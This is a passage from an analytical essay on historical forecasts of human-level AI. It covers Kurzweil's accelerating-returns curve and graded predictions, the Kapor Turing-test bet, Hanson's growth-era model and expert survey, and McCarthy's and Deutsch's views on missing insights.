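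He also gave the law a mathematical form, most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that each depends on the other:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil assumed that people also spend exponentially more on computing each year. Growth is then "doubly exponential": the growth rate also grows exponentially.

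The exponential result depends on the assumption that doubling knowledge doubles computing power. If useful ideas become harder to find, computing power might rise only with the square root of knowledge. With constant spending, the same equations would then make computing power, *V*, grow by a fixed amount each year rather than exponentially. Kurzweil thought his assumption was conservative, because separate innovations often multiply each other's effects. He may have been right about computers in the twentieth century, but he assumed the relationship without measuring it, so the equations don't show that the trend had to continue.

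### From the curve to the dates

Kurzweil fitted this curve to his data:

operations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second per $1,000 for 2000 and 10¹⁶ for 2023. In 2001, he estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 2005, he used 10¹⁶. Both times he gave 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that much computing, because the curve doubles every eleven months by then and a factor of two hardly changes the date. Even his figure for simulating every neuron in detail, 10¹⁹, would delay the date by less than nine years. He was not entirely consistent, since Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him as saying "around 2020".

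| Event | Kurzweil's year | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches a brain (2 × 10¹⁶) | 2010 | happened about 2012 |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain (10¹⁶) | about 2023 | late |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | open |
| The singularity | 2045 | open |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains (10²⁶) | about 2049 | open |

Kurzweil allowed six years between cheap hardware and the Turing test for developing software. He wrote that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected most of the rest to come from copying the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases of results were doubling every year, so he thought neuroscientists would understand enough by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that Kurzweil showed some measures of neuroscience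 were improving quickly, but never calculated how many years the remaining work would take.

AI Impacts also reconstructed the calculation behind 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ operations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. Each year's new computers will therefore add 10²⁶ operations per second, about as much as all living human brains.
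3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ operations per second, so each year's new computers will add a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil put the singularity at the third step because he did not think that merely equaling humanity's computing power would change life enough. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion times that power. With a threshold of a million times, his own curve would put the singularity about seven years earlier. The same curve puts the third step in 2049, so 2045 is a few years early even with his threshold.

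Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a period when technology changes so quickly that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expected people to merge with their machines. Vinge had used the word for the creation of superhuman intelligence. Despite the name, nothing in Kurzweil's model becomes infinite. He rejected equations such as dW/dt = W², which reach infinity on a definite date, because matter and energy seem to be finite.

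### The curve after 2005

Kurzweil's curve was fitted to past data and can now be tested against about twenty years of later data. Honigmann, who reviewed *The Singularity is Nearer* for *The Spectator*, wrote that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion by the time of the review. That is a 4,000-fold increase, or one doubling every 19 months. Kurzweil's curve implies a roughly 475,000-fold increase between 2005 and 2024. At 48 billion per dollar, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 1/200 of what he had forecast for 2023.

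In Kurzweil's partial defense, his figures for the years after 2000 assumed that computers would mostly do the simple arithmetic of neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation. This was a good guess about where the industry was going. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 at about 3,350 trillion operations per second in very low-precision arithmetic, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per $1,000 at the 2025 list price. On that measure, he was wrong by a factor of about six rather than 200.

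Exponential growth continued, but its rate stopped increasing. This matters for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns because many people had noticed that computers were getting cheaper exponentially, and his distinctive claim was that the rate would keep increasing.

### Objections to the law

The acceleration Kurzweil predicted did not happen, which supports an old complaint about curve fitting. His formula has three adjustable constants, so it can easily fit a smooth rise over one century and still be badly wrong about the next.

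His choice of machines is open to question too. Famous computers are often famous because they were unusually good, so a list of them may not represent what buyers could typically get. The economist William Nordhaus later compiled a larger set of machines and also found enormous gains, but he found a sharp break around the Second World War where Kurzweil had seen gradual acceleration. The broad trend is real, though the early part of the curve is doubtful.

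The objection about chosen data is much more damaging to Kurzweil's claims about technology in general. He wrote that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twentieth century contained only about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. He expected another twenty years' worth by 2014, and twenty more in the seven years after that. Unlike computer speed, progress in general has no unit of measurement. Anyone listing the great innovations of history will also remember more of the recent ones, which makes progress appear to accelerate whether or not it does.

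Other critics said that every exponential ends, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they run out of grass. Kurzweil agreed that this happens to any single technique but replied that a new one then takes over. Four such replacements in a century were decent evidence that a fifth was likely, but not that it was certain or would come on time. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticizes him for treating the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon by 2019 and still haven't. Graphics processors did more to keep prices falling, but they are also made of silicon.

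Kurzweil also narrowed the law. In 2001, he wrote that it applied to all of technology. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he limited it to information technologies, after people asked why razors had not gone from four blades to eight. He answered that shavers are not yet an information technology. This limit makes the law more plausible but harder to test, because a technology that fails to improve exponentially may not have become an information technology yet.

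Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, objected that faster hardware would not by itself produce the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes his case against human-level AI by 2045. He thought the software would require understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain in time.

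Kurzweil had already argued in 2005 that the missing software might be quite small. He wrote that the genetic difference between chimpanzees and people comes to a few hundred thousand bytes, and that the principles of speech recognition fit into a few pages of formulas. Both men were partly right. Neuroscientists still do not understand the brain in the detail Allen had in mind, but AI companies took his third route without waiting for them. The design of a language model does fit into a few pages, but the model is useless until it has learned from an enormous amount of text. Kurzweil partly foresaw this too. In 2001 he predicted that computers would be able to read with understanding by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read "all of the world's literature". But he mentioned this only in passing, and called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario".

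The economist John Quiggin doubted Kurzweil's whole account. Posting as John Q in *Singularity draft review* (2005), he summarized Kurzweil's claim that accelerating progress in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology would suddenly change what it means to be human. He reposted the review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost*, saying he saw little need to change it.

Quiggin has largely been right about nanotechnology and biotechnology. Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030, and nobody is close to building them. In computing, Quiggin's position was much easier to defend in 2012 than it is now. He later compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. That comparison fits Kurzweil worse than it fits most forecasters, because Kurzweil has kept the date he gave in 1999 for a machine passing the Turing test,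 which was thirty years away then and is three years away now.

### Marking the predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained long lists of forecasts for 2009, 2019 and later years, on subjects from jewelry to warfare. Very few forecasters have given critics so many predictions to grade. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI forecasts with Sotala, organized two volunteer audits. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements, and nine people rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. Another group of volunteers rated them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 raters, 24 of whom rated every statement.

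| Who marked | Year forecast | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil rated the remaining 12% of his forecasts "partially correct". As Luu, in *futurist predictions*, notes, other people often repeat his figure of 86%.

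One reason for the gap is that Kurzweil counted 12 forecasts as "essentially correct" because they were about to come true. For example, he had predicted a supercomputer running at 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was due to start one in 2012. But if he had not counted these forecasts as correct, he would still have given himself 78%, only eight percentage points less and nearly twice what Armstrong's first group gave him.

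Most of the difference comes from how he interpreted his own predictions. He had written that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct because they carried phones in their pockets. One of his examples was a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. To support his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, he counted music players and cameras as computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes the same criticism of his 2005 statement that "by 2010 computers will disappear", which he could defend by pointing out that many small processors are hidden inside other things.

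The volunteers probably made mistakes that counted against Kurzweil. Some may not have known about products that existed but were rare. A commenter on the first audit also pointed out that misunderstandings tend to hurt a forecaster, because a randomly garbled prediction is usually false. The two groups of volunteers differed by twelve points on identical statements, so neither figure is precise, but no plausible correction would bring 42% near 86%.

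Such a percentage is weak evidence of skill unless the statements were hard to get right. In the 2019 audit, the best-rated statement was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The next best was Kurzweil's more impressive prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political problem, with databases recording almost everything a person did. All the raters agreed that five statements were false, mostly ones about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

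The volunteers judged 42% of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions correct, but only 24% of his twenty-year predictions. This drop would be surprising if he had just been a few years too early about everything, because a delay of a few years should matter less over twenty years than over ten. It fits better with delays that grow with the length of the forecast, or with some of his predictions being wrong altogether.

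Some of Kurzweil's forecasts came true late. Another commenter on the first audit noticed in about 2020 that live captions, dictation and phone translation had become good only in the last few years, and judged that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology. (In 2020 the pandemic also briefly fulfilled his forecasts that most meetings and most lessons would be remote, for reasons unrelated to his method.) People who discussed the second audit suggested two rules for correcting him, either that he is about ten years early or that everything takes twice as long as he thinks. Applied to his 1999 forecast of the Turing test, the first rule gives 2039 and the second 2059, both of which now look too late.

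### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and a lifetime of experience, and that a careful interrogator would notice when these were missing. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

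Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. A committee of three, consisting of Kurzweil, Kapor and someone they both accept, chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with each foil and with the computer for two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The computer may lie about itself, and so may the foils. To pass, it must meet two conditions:

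- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the second condition only 56% of the time. Each session has at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, and the committee will have to decide this before anyone can say what a pass means. On the ranking alone, a perfect imitation of a person would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, but all three only 18% of the time.

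It will also have to decide who counts as human. The rules exclude anyone who has enhanced their intelligence with machine intelligence, including by using an external computer. In 2002 this was presumably meant to stop cheating, but read strictly, it now excludes much of the population.

The bet is still open, although machines have passed easier tests. In 2008, a chatbot called Elbot fooled three of 12 judges in an annual contest, one short of the 30% that Turing had mentioned. In 2014, the organizers of another contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed, published his own conversation with the program, and expected a long period of dubious claims. He had predicted such claims in 1990, writing that the first reported passes would rely on naive judges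 and too little time.

The experiments with language models are much more serious. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

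| | Jones and Bergen's experiment | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Length | five minutes for both conversations | two hours for each conversation |
| Interrogators | students and paid online participants | three judges chosen by a committee |
| Candidates | one person, one machine | three people, one machine |
| Standard | participants choose the machine at least half the time | the machine fools two judges and ranks high enough |

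This result easily meets the standard Turing set in 1950, but it is much weaker evidence about the bet. A judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and check whether it has learned, or look for knowledge that is too broad for one person. The models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4.5, but the main difficulty may be their training rather than their ability. Companies train models to be helpful and to admit that they are machines, while someone would have to choose to build the kind the bet requires, which hides most of what it knows for hours.

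Forecasters have been fairly confident that an AI will pass the test before 2030. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a public forecasting question about the bet, has shown a probability of 85% based on 524 people's forecasts. Kurzweil remarked in 2010 that if a computer passed in 2033, Kapor would get the money but his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct". This is a reasonable reply to people who expected the test to stand for centuries. He would still have missed the date, though four years would be a small error in a forecast made thirty years ahead.

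### Gadgets and AI

Kurzweil's method can produce a poor record on gadgets and a better one on AI. He forecast how much computing a dollar would buy, then imagined what people would do with it. This works best when computing is the main thing missing. In his 1990 book he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997, because chess programs improved steadily as computers got faster. Display glasses also needed better optics, better batteries, and customers willing to wear them. Cheap computing provided none of these, so the forecasts failed even though the computing power was available.

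This explanation has limits, because his record on AI is mixed. In 1990 he expected that by about the end of the century people would rely on computers to diagnose illnesses and make financial judgments at least as well as experts. The medical prediction was decades too early. His reputation on AI rests mainly on a forecast for 2029, a date that has not yet arrived, and people single it out from hundreds of others because it now looks good. Someone using the 2019 audit as a base rate would have given the 2029 forecast about a one in four chance of coming true.

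Kurzweil's 2029 forecast was also lucky in some respects. Brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 is behind his schedule, and the brain scans he expected to supply the software do not exist. The date remains plausible because companies spent far more than $1,000 on hardware and found a method that did not need the scans.

His date for the singularity, 2045, is less likely to come true through such luck, at least as he derived it. His Turing test forecast required computing to keep getting cheaper, which it did, but the 2045 calculation depends on the acceleration that stopped. It assumes that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ operations per second by then, which at the average pace since 2005 would happen in about 2089. AI may transform human life long before 2089, but if it does so in 2045, it won't be because Kurzweil's calculation was right.

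## Hanson and others, 1994 to 2012: analogy and missing insights

Kurzweil treated the history of technology as one acceleration, but Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec about supercomputers, thought economic growth had sped up in a few jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided human history into hunter-gatherer, farming and industrial eras. World output doubled at a regular interval within each era, and it grew more than a hundred times faster in each new era than in the one before. Hanson then tried to estimate when a fourth era might begin and how fast output would grow in it.

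### From three eras to a fourth

Nobody measured world output before modern times. Hanson used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred output from population because most people in the past lived near subsistence. The evidence for the earliest era is very thin. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article for IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson wrote that the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years. That 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years or so on average, but two estimates can't show whether growth was steady between them.

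| Era | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 so far |

Hanson included brains, though their doublings are in size rather than output, because he thought an economy could not begin until there was an animal with hands and a large enough brain.

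The date of 2020 for industry looks odd, but it follows from the way Hanson joined the eras together:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here *x* and *y* are the contributions of the old and new economies, and *a* controls how abruptly one replaces the other. A high value gives a sharp switch, as with farming (2.4), and a value near zero gives a gradual one, as with industry (0.094). In this model, the world economy of 2000, which doubled about every 15 years, was still moving toward a final doubling time of 6.3 years.

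Hanson assumed that the next era would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier eras had been faster than their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by 144 gives a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and dividing it by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, output would grow more than six million-fold in a year.

To estimate the date, Hanson assumed that industry would last through as many doublings as an earlier era. Farming dominated for 7.6 doublings. At 6.3 years each, that many doublings would take 48 years, which puts the next era at about 2068, counting from 2020. (Hanson's own figure, before rounding, was 2067.) He also tried holding several other things constant instead.

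| What Hanson assumed | Possible dates for the next era |
|---|---|
| Each era dominates for a similar number of doublings | 2067, 2075, 2120 |
| Each era adds a similar number of doublings to output | 1976, 1996, 2072 |
| The same, with a simpler formula and four eras since brains | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson made the calculation. The simpler formula also gave doubling times from 18 days to four years. He concluded only that a change was likely within the next century, perhaps with a doubling time as short as two weeks.

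His conclusion also changed between versions. In the early version that Hanson (1998) announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, the next era might come within about 50 years, with output doubling every one month to four years. In a later version of the full paper, he wrote that the data "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within a century. In a separate 1998 paper, summarized in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he based his estimate on the supply of investment and put the change about a century and a half away.

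Hanson tested the model by refitting it to data only up to 1900. It got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the changeover in 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. He concluded that the model was less reliable on timing than on growth rates.

Growth has also been slower than Hanson's formula predicted. At the changeover, the formula makes total growth the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.7% a year in 2020. World output has grown by roughly 3% to 3.5% a year since 2000, so its doubling time has moved further from 6.3 years. This counts against his preferred version of the industrial era, though it doesn't rule out a later jump.

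The main alternative, a single curve that accelerates smoothly, also has problems. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study economic output over such a long span. His eras fitted the output data much better than a curve of von Foerster's kind, with an average error of under 2% compared with 10%. But a good fit to uncertain data does not settle how many jumps there were. *A note on historical economic growth* treats only the speed of the modern phase as undisputed, and leaves open whether that phase was a new kind of growth or part of a continuous acceleration.

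### A date without a cause

Hanson first estimated when growth would jump, using a calculation that did not involve computers, and then asked what could cause the jump. His estimate therefore gives a date for AI only indirectly, and only if AI causes the jump.

Hanson found the cause mostly by elimination. Improving one part of an economy yields less and less unless the other parts improve too, so the cause had to affect nearly everything. Farming, mining, energy and transport each made up a small share of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing equipment, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of US output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages. He concluded that the most likely cause was a machine that could replace human labor. He had already argued in 1994 that human-level AI would put ordinary people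 out of work if it was cheap to run and easy to copy.

Hanson thought the best chance of human-level AI within a century was to scan a human brain in detail and simulate each part, without first understanding how the mind works. Factories could then make simulated workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and these workers would get cheaper as computers did. This argument is much stronger than the one for the date, because it explains why growth would speed up. However, nobody has emulated a human brain, and the AI of 2026 came from ordinary AI research, which Hanson thought would take longer.

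Hanson's account of past jumps also suggests a test. He noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy took around a century to double. Industrial growth may therefore have existed on a small scale long before it dominated the economy. If the next era starts the same way, some small activity should already be doubling every few weeks. The best example he could offer was computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years.

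Economists who study AI now mostly expect a slower change. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, compares the economy to a chain, in which the tasks that machines still can't do hold back the rest. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, semiconductors and the internet. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost everything, but he says this could take decades. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are growing extremely fast but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year for advanced economies, which would double output in about 16 years.

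None of this refutes Hanson, whose forecast runs until about 2100. He also agreed that most tasks depend on one another, and he expected the jump only after machines could do nearly all of them. A plausible cause of the jump has emerged since 1998, but so far there is no sign of the jump itself.

### Would the pattern survive a different history?

Hanson's model is hard to criticize on its own terms because it makes so few assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala call such a model non-causal, meaning that it extends a pattern without explaining what produces it. They proposed a "counterfactual resiliency" test, in which one imagines a slightly different history, changing only things the model ignores, and asks whether the model would still have worked.

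Hanson's method makes the forecast depend on ancient crop yields, though it is hard to see why these should affect when people build intelligent machines. Suppose farmers had found crops so productive that output doubled every 455 years instead of every 909, while every era began on the same date. Farming would then have lasted for about 15 doublings. The speed-up from farming to industry would have been 72 times instead of 144, so a forecaster using Hanson's method would expect the next doubling time to be 4.6 weeks instead of 2.3. The predicted date would move from 2067 to about 2115.

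If human brains were easy to preserve and scan, engineers might have copied one decades earlier. Hanson's model would still give the same date, because its data, the growth rates of hunting and farming, would not have changed.

A defender could call the first example unfair, because Hanson suggested that a new mode of growth might become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. In that case, better crops would have brought industry sooner, and the number of doublings would have stayed about the same. This reply is reasonable, but it adds a cause to a model that had none. Armstrong and Sotala wanted the test to expose hidden assumptions of this kind. In their own example, anyone who thinks Protestantism was both a historical accident and essential to the Industrial Revolution has to reject Hanson's model, which treats industry as more or less bound to arrive on time.

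The history of farming partly supports each side. People invented it independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, so it was probably not an accident. But the most likely reason for the timing is that the last ice age had ended, and Hanson's model does not include climate.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible views of how technology and society develop. Moore's law did much better. If one chip company had failed or one inventor had chosen another career, others would probably have kept the trend going. Armstrong and Sotala thought the trend depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

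The test probably favors Moore's law partly because there was more data. By 2012 chips had gone through more than twenty doublings, while Hanson had three jumps, one of them involving brains. The test also depends on what people can easily imagine, and most people find it easier to imagine changes to ancient history than to the recent chip industry. A trend can be robust to changes in history and still run into physical limits. The test did not predict that price-performance would grow more slowly after 2012, even though markets survived and there was no global collapse.

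### Five percent in twenty years

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on one of his old subjects, the use of probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that this area had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He then asked experts in other subfields the same question whenever he met them, until 2017.

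He calculated that if a field covers a fraction *p* of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/*p* years, of which 20 have passed. At 10%, 180 years remain, and at 5%, 380 remain.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Speeding up? | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | reasoning by analogy | 5% | no | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | knowledge representation | 10% | no | 180 |
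| Claire Cardie, 2013 | language | 20% | not reported | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | robotic grasping | under 1% | yes | over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | language | 10% | yes, for five years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | robotics | 5% | yes, for five years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not reported | over 3,980 |

There were exceptions. Boi Faltings said that programs had already passed people twenty years earlier at solving problems with many constraints. But AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) found that about half the answers were between 5% and 10%. Hanson inferred that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

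The method had some merits. Experts know more about their field's past than its future, and a question about the past gives them less reason to be hopeful about their own projects. Hanson also asked them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might have counted only the areas that had gone well.

The result was still badly wrong about language. Cardie's answer implied human-level ability in about 2093, and Kautz's in about 2196. By 2026, language models could translate, converse and answer difficult questions well enough that researchers mostly tested them on harder tasks. The models could also solve most of the short letter puzzles that Mitchell had used to study analogy.

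The extrapolation assumed that progress would continue at a constant rate, although the resources behind it were growing exponentially. Suppose a goal requires a millionfold increase in some resource that grows a thousandfold every twenty years. After twenty years, researchers have a thousandth of what they need. Linear extrapolation would put the goal almost 20,000 years away, but they will reach it in another twenty. Nobody knows whether ability in AI depends on computing power in this way. Still, an expert who judged progress by what programs could do might honestly report 5% shortly before most of the improvement arrived.

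"Current rates" is also hard to apply over centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years after 2020 for human-level AI, based on Hanson's answers. If computing power kept growing a thousandfold every twenty years, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ in that time, which is physically absurd. Slower growth would not be a continuation of current rates.

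Hanson also mistakenly treated progress in each subfield as separate. Large neural networks improved language, vision and speech alike, and an expert on the older methods of one subfield had little reason to expect a method from outside to replace them. Robotic grasping gained less from these networks, so Dollar's answer has held up better than Cardie's, although a wait of two thousand years already looks far too long.

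AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reported that only one expert had noticed any acceleration. By the end of the poll, four of the nine experts who commented on the pace had noticed it, including all three who commented after the middle of 2015.

The choice of experts also mattered. AI Impacts applied the same arithmetic to a much larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and got a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while answers from the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. The veterans' averages may have included long periods when little happened. Newcomers may also have overrated recent progress, but their estimate was closer in this case.

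Hanson remained skeptical, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the AI boom then under way did not look different from earlier ones. He argued that people who don't know how much research remains should assume they are somewhere in the middle, not five years from the end. That was a fair rule for someone with no other information, but forecasters also had evidence from the growth of computing power and the recent acceleration.

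### Waiting for ideas

John McCarthy thought nobody could predict the date of human-level AI by measuring past progress, because the field still lacked some basic ideas. McCarthy (2004) asked in his lectures when it would arrive and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers believed "new fundamental ideas are required" and that the date was therefore unpredictable. Many of his colleagues had been far more confident in symbolic programs in the 1960s.

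He still believed, as he had in his reply to Moravec, that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. When a program needed enormous amounts of computation to match a person, he took this as evidence that its designers did not understand the task. His example was Go, and he called the poor quality of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". People divide a Go position into parts, study each one and then consider how they interact, but nobody had worked out how to make a program do this well.

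McCarthy had been giving the same range, 5 to 500 years, since the 1970s, and the 27 years of research between his 1977 statement and his 2004 lecture had not narrowed it. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is √(5 × 500), or 50 years. Counting from the 1977 statement gives 2027, and counting from the 2004 lecture gives 2054. McCarthy proposed neither date, and 2027 looks impressive only by accident. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres quotes a longer version of McCarthy's joke about the Einsteins the field needed, with two Maxwells and five Faradays added. Even taken seriously, the joke gives a number of discoveries but no rate at which they occur.

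In a 2012 essay, the physicist David Deutsch went further and gave no date. He argued that the laws of physics allow a computer to do anything a brain can do, so human-level AI must be possible. But he thought nobody understood how people create new explanations, and that programmers could not write a program to do it without that understanding. Armstrong and Sotala summarize him as claiming that AI needs a fundamental new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Deutsch allowed that a single idea might be enough, so the wait could be short or very long.

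McCarthy was right that his field lacked important ideas. Researchers still had to find better ways to train deep networks, and the transformer did not exist until 2017. He also said that the next thousandfold increase in computer speed would not be enough. At 18 months per doubling, that increase would have taken until about 2019, when there was still no human-level AI.

McCarthy was much less successful in judging which ideas were missing. In 2004 he also answered "no" when he asked whether bigger neural networks would be enough, and size turned out to matter a great deal. In 2016 a program built around neural networks beat one of the best Go players in the world. It learned to judge positions from examples and from playing against itself, without its designers writing down a theory of how people divide up the board. McCarthy had assumed that designers had to understand an ability before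 they could give it to a machine.

Deutsch made the same assumption, and the AI of 2026 is strong evidence against it for most intellectual tasks. He could reply that these systems still do not create explanations as people do. That would preserve his claim, but he would need to describe a test that a machine could pass. Without one, no evidence could disprove his view, and it does not help predict dates.

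### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight explains why McCarthy's range was so wide, because someone waiting for an insight doesn't know how much of the search remains. Even grind is easier for outsiders to forecast, since managers estimate projects better when they are not working on them. Armstrong and Sotala thought copying a brain was one of the few proposals for AI that anyone had convincingly shown to need only grind.

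They also saw one possible way to reduce the uncertainty. If several different insights could each lead to AI, the first success might be easier to predict than any particular insight. But a forecaster would need good reasons to think such alternatives existed.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, and guessed that it was probably not close. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, published that month).

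That guess was less bad than it looks. In 2012 the problem was 153 years old. A forecaster who knew only this and assumed 2012 was equally likely to fall anywhere in the problem's lifetime would have put the chance of a solution by 2026 at 14/(153 + 14), or 8%. Events with an 8% chance do happen, and one early proof is no evidence against the wide error bars that Armstrong and Sotala had recommended.

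The proof also does not show that insight was predictable in 2012. Studying number theory at the time would not have pointed to 2026. A better forecast would have required predicting that AI would become good at mathematics, which was the harder question the example was meant to clarify.

The proof weakens the distinction between grind and insight. Companies built Claude largely through what Armstrong and Sotala would have called grind, using more chips, more data and many small improvements. Claude could then help find the missing ideas in a famous problem. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So forecasters can no longer assume that a problem will resist large amounts of computing just because it needs an insight.

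AI itself needed more than grind. People found the transformer and the other main ideas before machines could help much, and nobody had predicted when those ideas would come. Mathematical proofs are also unusually easy to check, so a machine can try many approaches and discard the failures. Many of the ideas that AI research may still need are harder to test. Even in mathematics, some insights remain out of reach. Armstrong and Sotala's other example, whether P equals NP, was still an open question in early December 2026. It asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

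## Surveys of researchers, 1972 to 2012

Most pollsters asked researchers when human-level AI would arrive, and so recorded the views of many who never published a forecast. Hanson instead asked experts how far their fields had already come.

### The poll of 1972

Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published the earliest known poll. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he reported the answers of 67 computer scientists from Britain and the United States who worked on machine intelligence or something close to it. They had estimated the number of years before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Their options were apparently 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, or more than 50. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) shows how the answers were split.

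| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
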